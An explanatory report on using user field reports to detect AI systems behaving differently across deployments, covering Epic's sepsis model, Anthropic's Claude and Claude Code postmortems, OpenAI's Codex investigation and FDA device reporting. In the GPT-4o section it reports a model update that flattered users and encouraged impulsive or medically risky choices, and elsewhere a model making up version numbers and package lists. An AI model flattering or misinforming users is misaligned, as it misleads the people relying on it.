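# Using Field Reports to Detect Inconsistent Behavior Across AI Deployments

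## What does it mean for the same AI system to behave differently in different places?

An AI system sold under one name usually runs in many places at once. Several hundred hospitals may install the same program for predicting which patients will become seriously ill, each with its own records, laboratory and alarm settings. The developer of a language model (a program that writes text by predicting one word, or piece of a word, at a time) may offer it on its own website, through cloud companies and inside other firms' products. Buyers expect these copies to behave alike, but sometimes they don't. The people who work with a badly behaving copy are well placed to notice because they see its output every day, while the developer mostly sees totals. People in medicine and road safety have long asked whether such reports can reveal differences between copies of a product, but the question is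 fairly new in AI.

A *deployment* is one AI system as it runs for one group of users. It includes the model, the hardware it runs on, its instructions, the tools it can use and the local data it reads. *Nominally similar deployments* share a product name or label, so users expect the same behavior from each. Their behavior is *heterogeneous* when it differs by more than random variation would explain. If a predictor misses half the cases in one hospital and a fifth in another, and the counts are large enough to rule out chance, the two deployments behave heterogeneously.

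A *field report* is an account of a problem from someone who encountered it in ordinary use, whether or not it caused harm. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. One incident may produce ten reports or none. *Name it to tame it*, which presents an OECD expert group's definitions, limits "incident" to actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The broader sense of "incident" is more useful for comparing deployments, because a fault may injure one patient while a nurse catches the same fault before it harms another.

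Report counts mean little without *exposure*, which is how much a deployment is used, measured in sessions, patients or miles. Suppose one hospital sends 40 reports after running a system on 100,000 patients, and another sends 10 after running it on 5,000. The second hospital's reporting rate is five times as high.

### Where two deployments can diverge

In hosted AI, the name of a model identifies less than most users assume. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a public model name as a route to a service whose configuration the provider assembles at the moment of the request. The same name can lead to different configurations depending on the time, the region, the account or the machine that answers. Differences can enter at any of these layers:

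- Model version. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations ran the second version of a sepsis predictor made by Epic Systems, a large US vendor of medical-record software, while more than 100 still ran the first, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.
- Numerical precision. A host can store a model's internal numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory, a switch that Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, could detect from the model's answers alone.
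- Hardware and serving software. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* (2025), found hosts whose servers cut answers off at a shorter length than the hosts advertised.
- Request routing. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, failed to pass one host the setting for how long a model should reason, so Epoch AI measured the same performance at all three levels.
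- System prompt and harness. The system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's words, and the harness is the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on a set of programming tasks by up to 11%, and that of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by up to 15%, as Epoch AI reports.
- Staged rollout. A provider may give an update to one account in twenty for a week before everyone else gets it.
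- Local data and workflow. Epic's newer sepsis model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one.
- User population. A chatbot that advises on medicines may serve a clinic well where patients write in English and badly where they write in Vietnamese.

Hardware is probably the layer people least expect to matter. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can change with the type and number of chips. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). Each model always chose its most probable next word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the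 same question, "have" was slightly more probable than "know", at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups in a common 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers shift the accuracy substantially. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point, which is a better guide to the variation a user might see.

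### Sites, dates and groups of users

A difference between sites occurs when two hospitals, or two hosts of one language model, run the same version on the same day and get different results. A difference over time appears within one site, before and after a change. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model kept its name throughout. A difference between groups of users can exist within one site on one day. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for this in Epic's newer sepsis model, comparing patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major departure from that pattern.

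In practice, differences between sites, versions, users and dates are hard to tell apart. Hospitals upgrade on different dates, so a difference between two hospitals in a given month may be due to different versions. During a staged rollout, a change over time looks like a difference between users until every account has the update. Anyone who receives a complaint without the version, site and date has little chance of working out which kind of difference it reflects.

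A single model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Language models normally choose each word at random, favoring the more probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable word and its answers should be identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

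The researchers traced this to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, and the batch size alters the order in which numbers are added. The rounding errors described above then lead to different answers. When the researchers replaced the routines that depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same.

Two colleagues who get different answers from the same product have learned almost nothing about whether their deployments differ. Deployments behave differently when they go wrong at different rates. Two that each give a wrong dose in 2% of answers behave alike, however much the individual answers vary. If one of them had a rate of 6%, they would behave differently, even though most answers from both would look equally good. The distinction is not always clear, because a site whose server is always busy may get a consistently different mix of answers from a site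 whose server is quiet. Leshin and colleagues concede that such constant variation can make it hard to tell a change from an endpoint (the network address at which a provider serves a model) that was never quite stable.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of one product performing differently across sites comes from medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scored every hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model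 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations.

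Only part of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 can be the effect of moving the model to a new hospital, because the way performance was measured also changed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

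A later study of nine hospitals is better evidence that the site itself mattered. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022, and according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained each hospital's score, which ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of encounters, had the two lowest scores. The pattern was less consistent among the other hospitals, where one with a sepsis rate of 6.5% scored 0.60 and another with 7.2% scored 0.69.

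All this concerns a model that Epic has since replaced. The second version, from 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025, with one definition of sepsis for all of them. It beat the old model everywhere. It also varied a good deal:

| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a first-hour blood count |
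|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 38.9% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 71.5% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60.3% | 20.0% |

The thresholds may matter more to a nurse than the AUROC. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of its cases, and staff would see no sign of the problem on the screen. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on sepsis that begins before patients arrive than on sepsis that begins in the hospital, and that slow blood count results leave more patients without a usable score at some sites. With only four sites, these explanations are plausible but not established. Clinicians were also already seeing the model's alerts, which may have influenced the tests and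 prescriptions that define a case and so made the model look more accurate than it was.

Medical imaging systems also perform differently from site to site. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) tested 41 models for outlining brain tumors at 32 institutions on six continents. Most models did well at most sites and poorly at several, and the top-ranked one failed on some cases even at institutions that had supplied its training data. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), one product found between 58% and 83% of lung nodules and masses, depending on the center, although one of the four centers had only eight such patients, too few to support much of a conclusion.

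### Why tests before release miss such differences

A pre-release test normally examines one configuration. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, kept the model, harness and programming tasks fixed and varied only the available memory and processing power. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between the tightest and most generous setups. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the model could try approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. A customer who runs the same agent on a small machine is therefore using a configuration the developer may never have tested.

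The configuration also keeps changing after the test. OpenAI has included a code in some of its models' responses that identifies the setup behind each one. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months in 2026, under six model names, keeping the prompt, account and settings constant. The model name with the fewest different codes, a dated version that OpenAI documents as fixed, returned 37, and the one with the most returned 223. A new code does not prove that the answers changed, since OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers. But because the codes change, outsiders cannot tell whether a setup tested in March is still in use in May.

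Even a test on live traffic can miss a fault that affects only a small share of requests. If a share *s* of requests takes a faulty path, and the failure rate is *p*₁ on that path and *p*₀ elsewhere, the overall failure rate is (1 − *s*)*p*₀ + *s**p*₁, so the fault raises the average by only *s*(*p*₁ − *p*₀). If 2% of requests take the faulty path and fail 30% of the time instead of 5%, the average rises from 5% to 5.5%. Even if all of those requests failed, it would reach only 6.9%. Anthropic advises skepticism about gaps of less than 3 points between scores on agentic programming tests unless the setups match, and by that standard a total failure for one user in fifty would count as noise. Some of the faults that users of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex encountered in 2025 also affected only part of the traffic.

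Breaking results down by site helps, and *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, recommends it over pooled averages alone. But a developer can only break results down by categories it has recorded. It may know which hospital a score came from but not that the laboratory there is slow at night. The night staff know this, but their complaints are hard to interpret without something to compare them with. In Anthropic's account of how teams build AI agents, teams without systematic tests hear from users that the agent feels worse and cannot tell a real decline from noise.

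## Have user reports exposed such differences?

User complaints led AI companies to real faults at least four times in 2025 and 2026. In three cases the faults affected only some users, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another and the companies took weeks to explain them. In the fourth, nearly everyone received the same bad update, and the company withdrew it within days. Most information about the causes comes from the companies, because outsiders cannot see which server answered a request or what instructions went with it.

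### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic offers its Claude models through its own apps and API (the interface other programs use to send requests to a model), Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how the company missed that aim in the late summer of 2025, when three separate faults overlapped.

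On August 5, 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (the way a service spreads requests over its machines) unintentionally sent many more ordinary requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

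A customer's chance of encountering this fault depended on which platform they used. On Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic. On Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004%, or fewer than one in 250,000. A firm that used Sonnet 4 through Google had practically no chance of noticing anything, while a firm that used it through Anthropic's API could have had repeated problems over a weekend. A user with access to both could in principle have found the difference by sending them the same questions.

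The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each and 800 of the 100,000 requests go wrong. If the errors fall at random, hardly anyone gets more than three bad answers, and most people ignore them. If the errors come in runs of 20, then 40 people get 20 bad answers each and the other 960 get none. The 40 will say the product is broken and the 960 will say it works fine, and both groups will be describing their own experience accurately. In the real case, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

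Meanwhile, Anthropic introduced two more faults, neither of which affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. On August 25, a misconfiguration made some TPU servers occasionally assign a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A reply to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

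The other fault was in the code that chooses each token, and it shows why user reports can be hard to act on. Before picking a token at random, a model narrows the choice to a list of the more probable ones. On TPUs, many chips share this work. In December 2024, engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list because some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, which produced different top-ranked tokens. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem.

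The patch had been hiding a different fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. Without the patch, the shortcut could produce entirely the wrong tokens, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Even if a user reported the exact prompt and the exact bad answer, engineers might never be able to reproduce the failure.

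Users had been complaining since early August, but at first Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the ones it usually received. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. They jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two because such changes were routine.

The company's tests had not shown the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the finished program does not count mistakes the agent corrected along the way, though a person watching it work would see them. Privacy rules also limit when engineers may read a conversation, particularly one the user has not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not readily open the conversation behind an angry social media post. Three faults were also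 producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints taken together looked like random bad luck.

The explanation came out in stages. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes an early notice that attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software rollout. Willison found this notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In its running incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported two bugs on September 9 and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later, it added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models.

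Users deserve much of the credit for that addition. Engineers had already found the token-selection fault in a small model, Haiku 3.5, and removed it there on September 4. They then noticed that users were reporting problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and removed it there on September 12. It is still unclear whether the fault affected Sonnet 4. Engineers could not reproduce it on that model, but they rolled back the code as a precaution.

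### Claude Code, March and April 2026

After these faults, Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on its live servers. When complaints about Claude Code began to mount in March 2026, it could immediately confirm that the servers and the API were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on April 23, traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code's harness. These changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the same models directly through the API.

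On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Some users had found that the model thought so long the screen appeared frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort would reduce intelligence only slightly. Users soon began to say that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default. On April 7, the company reversed the change and called it the wrong tradeoff.

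On March 26, engineers released a change to Claude Code that was meant to reduce the cost of resuming old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its own reasoning, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

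The same bug stopped Claude Code from reusing stored copies of earlier text, which make repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this caused other users' complaints that their usage limits ran out too fast. Anyone sorting complaints by subject would have separated these from the complaints about forgetting. The bug also started only after an hour's break, so a programmer who finished each job in one sitting would never have encountered it.

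On April 16, after several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with it, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. (In a tool call, an agent reads a file, edits one or runs a program.) That same day, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that users had spent weeks comparing anecdotes and benchmarks to work out what had changed. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests, deleting one line of the system prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

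Anthropic's employees use Claude Code heavily but did not notice the problem, partly because they were not using quite the same product as the public. An internal experiment and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning made the March 26 bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it. Staff use tests only one deployment, and that deployment is unusual. The company has since said that more of its employees will use the exact public version.

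#### The Laurenzo analysis

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo posted it at the start of April on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. With it came an analysis of 6,852 session files from the logs of another programmer, Ben Vanik, covering January 30 to April 1. Claude did the analysis and wrote it up. The full version, by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers 234,760 tool calls and divides them into periods:

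| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are much better measures than "it feels worse", because an agent that edits a file without reading it first will break things, just as a programmer would.

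The analysis also offered a cause, concluding that Anthropic was rationing the model's reasoning according to how busy its servers were. Claude Code gradually stopped showing this reasoning between March 5 and 12, and Vanik's work had visibly deteriorated by March 8, the day the hidden share passed half. The analysis estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a coded signature attached to each piece. Where both were visible, signature length and reasoning length had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the median piece of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters to about 720 in late February, before any of it was hidden.

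Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not the model's thinking. The logs on a user's computer no longer contained the reasoning text, however, which could have misled an analysis based on them. Cherny named two changes that did affect reasoning. On February 9, the new model Opus 4.6 launched with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. The medium default, which Cherny called a "sweet spot" for most users, followed in early March.

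Laurenzo was right about the main point, that Claude Code had got worse, and reduced reasoning was part of the cause. The postmortem does not support the rest of the diagnosis. Its three causes include neither hidden reasoning nor server load, and the decline in the logs starts in mid-February, weeks before the first confirmed change. Reasoning disappeared from view on March 5 to 12, just after the default effort fell on March 4, so the apparent link between hidden reasoning and worse performance may reflect the lower effort instead, and timing alone cannot separate the two.

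The logs are also weaker evidence than their size suggests. Judging by the percentages, the good period contains only about 1,160 edits, against nearly 15,000 in the bad one. The number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first week and the second, within the supposedly good period and before adaptive thinking arrived. Vanik also went from running at most three simultaneous sessions in February to between five and ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. A script for catching evasive phrases from the model ("good stopping point", "should I continue?") fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik wrote it in response to such phrases, so earlier ones may simply not have been counted.

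The evidence on server load is also weak. The analysis identifies 5 p.m. Pacific time as the worst hour, with a median of 423 characters of reasoning, but its own list includes a lower figure, 373, for 7 p.m. Over the whole period after March 8, the model reasoned more during US working hours than outside them, the opposite of what many users suspected.

Still, the postmortem may not fully explain what happened to Vanik. In the discussion where bcherny replied, the analyst wrote that the poor results came with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. The March 4 change of default should not have affected anyone with those settings, and the March 26 bug came less than a week before the logs end. If the settings were in place throughout, the three confirmed faults do not explain most of the measured decline.

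Cherny's reply has held up on the display change, which nobody has shown to affect the model's thinking, but not on the medium default, which the company soon abandoned. The tone of the early replies also lost Anthropic goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that users were largely to blame, and that some cancelled their subscriptions.

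The size of the decline remains unclear. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure covers defects, security problems and unfinished tasks in one firm's work, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 3%, which measures the effect of one instruction on one test. A firm that ran long sessions with breaks could have suffered far more than the average customer.

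### Codex, October 2025

Many users also complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the complaints grew around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. OpenAI's staff saw no decline in their own use of the product, and its main statistics looked normal, but the company still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on October 31 on behalf of the Codex team, reports the results.

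The team began by rebuilding the feedback command. In the new version, users chose "bug", "good result", "bad result" or "other" and could add a description. Engineers could then trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the hardware that had run the model. The team publicized the command to get enough reports to notice if one group of servers or one type of chip was producing an abnormal share of the bad results. Soon engineers were sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

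The team also tried to make deployments more alike so there would be fewer differences to investigate. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers had. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a function on for some users and off for others, and started removing 80 more. Each flag can double the number of configurations in use, so removing them was probably worthwhile regardless of what had caused the complaints.

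The investigation found a difference between machines, but the complaints did not reveal it. The team trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention (whether people kept using Codex) from the AI model, program version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription type. It also ran tests on each type of hardware. The tests showed slight problems on some older machines, the retention data gave this some support, and OpenAI took those machines out of service.

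Tibo gives no figures for the size of the effect, so it is hard to say whether any user could have noticed it. Retention has the advantage of including people who never complain, but it is a crude measure because people stop using a programming tool for many reasons.

What the feedback did expose was a collection of smaller problems:

- Some answers switched languages in mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. Engineers traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that restricts which tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. Fewer than 0.25% of sessions had the problem.
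- Long conversations went badly. When a conversation nearly fills the space a model can read, Codex has the model write a summary and start again from that, which OpenAI calls compaction. Tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning.
- The model sometimes deleted a file and created it again when an edit failed. This works unless something interrupts it between the two steps.
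- Tasks seemed slow. Response times had actually improved overall, but the submitted conversations showed the model retrying failed tasks with longer and longer time limits.

Users' complaints about slowness and OpenAI's averages can both be right. OpenAI measured how fast its servers responded and saw an improvement, while users measured how long they waited for a finished job. With compaction, by contrast, two people on identical servers would get different quality if one kept long conversations and the other short ones. Someone who gradually moved to longer conversations would experience this as the product getting worse.

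The team also ruled out several possible causes. Tests of program versions from 0.40 onward, web search and two months of prompt changes found no decline. Engineers reviewed over 100 changes to the software that carries requests to the model and found that it had begun adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, which did not affect performance. Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained the complaints and that a mixture of small faults and changing habits probably did. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, complaints that "Codex has got worse" had half a dozen unrelated causes.

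### GPT-4o, April 2025

The update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable was a far simpler case. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday.

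Several features of this problem help explain why it took days when the Claude faults took weeks. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that it seemed to affect all ChatGPT users, whatever their purpose, and that it made for funny or alarming posts. People shared examples of the model supporting conspiracy theories or encouraging someone to stop taking medication, and readers could try something similar and get a similar answer. The complaints also agreed with each other, which those about Claude never did. Dai and colleagues warn that many serious faults affect only a small share of users and would never make a popular post.

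OpenAI also had the advantage of knowing which update to undo. The complaints followed one released on Thursday, so engineers could restore the old model without understanding what was wrong with the new one. The rollback itself briefly left free and paying users with different versions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on April 29 that free users already had the old version back and that paying customers would get it later that day.

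The case also shows that some kinds of feedback can hide a fault. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. The results of the company's standard tests looked good too, although none of the tests measured sycophancy. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user reactions and test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

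Users' ratings may even have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it suspects that this weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A click records whether someone liked an answer, and people often like being flattered, so a company that counted only clicks could have seen its scores rise while the model got worse. Written complaints usually come from people who have noticed a pattern, or have seen others get the same praise for a terrible idea.

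### What users knew and what only the companies knew

The dates show how much the cases differ. Where a company did not say when it found a cause, the table gives the date of the fix, which is the latest the cause could have been found.

| Fault | Introduced | First complaints | Cause found | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Early August | By September 4 | September 4; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16, later on Bedrock |
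| Claude: stray characters | August 25, 2025 | No separate date | By September 2 | September 2 |
| Claude: token selection | August 25–26, 2025 | No separate date | By September 4 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | Soon after release | Deliberate change, known from the start | April 7 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | March 26, 2026 | No separate date | By April 10 | April 10 |
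| Claude Code: word limits | April 16, 2026 | No separate date | By April 20 | April 20 |
| Codex: several small problems | Mostly undated | Around September 15, 2025 | Late October | Some by October 31, others later |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | April 24–25, 2025 | By April 27 | Update identified by April 27; likely reasons published May 2 | April 28–29 |

The first fix for the Claude routing fault came 30 days after the fault began. The change to Claude Code's default effort lasted 34 days before its reversal, and the GPT-4o rollback began four days after the update.

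In all four cases, users noticed a problem that the companies' tests had missed or, with GPT-4o, did not cover. The reports most useful for finding a cause described strange, specific symptoms that could not be ordinary variation. Thai in an English answer and Korean in an explanation of code were rare, but each led engineers to a definite bug. Reports that the model seemed lazier or less intelligent were far more common but much harder to use, because a model that is working properly also writes bad code some of the time.

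Users could rarely tell where the problem was. In August 2025, people using Claude could not see which kind of server or chip had answered them, or whether consecutive messages had gone to the same machine. They also could not know that a colleague on Bedrock was nearly a hundred times less likely to be affected by the routing fault at its peak. Anthropic had the routing records and the list of recent changes, but the records did not show which answers had been bad.

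Progress could be quick when someone combined user reports with company records. After the argument over the Laurenzo analysis, one dissatisfied user gave Cherny the identification numbers of five conversations. Cherny, again posting as bcherny, read all five and compared them with Anthropic's records. The user had been running at high effort on every request, so the lower default was not to blame. In several places the model had made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The user could see that these were false, but only Anthropic could see that the model had done no reasoning on exactly those turns. On the turns with deep reasoning, its answers were correct.

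Cherny suggested temporarily turning off adaptive thinking. The user tried it and reported similar results. Anthropic's postmortem about two weeks later did not list adaptive thinking among its three causes, so five conversations from one person had produced only a promising lead.

Because the companies control the records, everyone else also has to take their word for the numbers. The 0.8% of misrouted requests and the 0.25% of Codex sessions come from firms with an interest in describing their faults as small and accidental. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, and no evidence contradicts this. But it also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and users cannot test from outside whether demand affects quality. Most users cannot even compare a product with its past versions. Claude Code deletes old session logs after a few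 weeks unless the user changes a setting, and Vanik could date the decline only because he had kept his logs.

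## What do medical device adverse-event reports reveal, and what do they miss?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose how much to tell the public about the faults their users had noticed, but US rules require makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). MAUDE has accumulated millions of reports over many years, some of them about AI, so it is useful for judging how much people's accounts of faulty products can show.

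### How a report reaches the FDA

Suppose a program that analyzes heart scans misses a narrowed artery, and the patient has a heart attack a week later. The error goes unreported unless someone suspects the program. If hospital staff think it may have contributed to the injury, the hospital has ten working days to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. The manufacturer has only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

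A malfunction that hurt nobody is also reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). But hospitals have no duty to report such malfunctions.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction that could cause either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA, 30 days | To the FDA, 30 days | To the FDA, 30 days |
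| Importer | To the FDA and manufacturer, 30 days | To the FDA and manufacturer, 30 days | To the manufacturer, 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and manufacturer, 10 working days | To the manufacturer, 10 working days | No duty |
| Clinicians, patients and families | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, so most of what the public can read about a device has passed through the company that sells it.

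The form has fields for the date of the event, the patient's outcome, the reporter's occupation and the type of place where the event happened, such as a hospital or a home. It also has fields for the device's brand, model, serial number and identifier. The manufacturer classes the event as a death, an injury or a malfunction, picks codes for the problem and notes whether it examined the device. The most useful details are usually in the free-text description. The form has no field for settings such as the score that triggers a hospital's alarm, and the rules generally bar the FDA from revealing which hospital filed a report. An outsider therefore couldn't compare two hospitals even if every field were filled in.

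Reports also arrive late. A study in the medical journal *The BMJ* covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event, and another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, according to MedTech Dive. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Lateness was more common for the riskiest class of device (22.4%) than for the least risky (6.9%), according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. If a company files a year's backlog in a single month, its product will suddenly seem dangerous.

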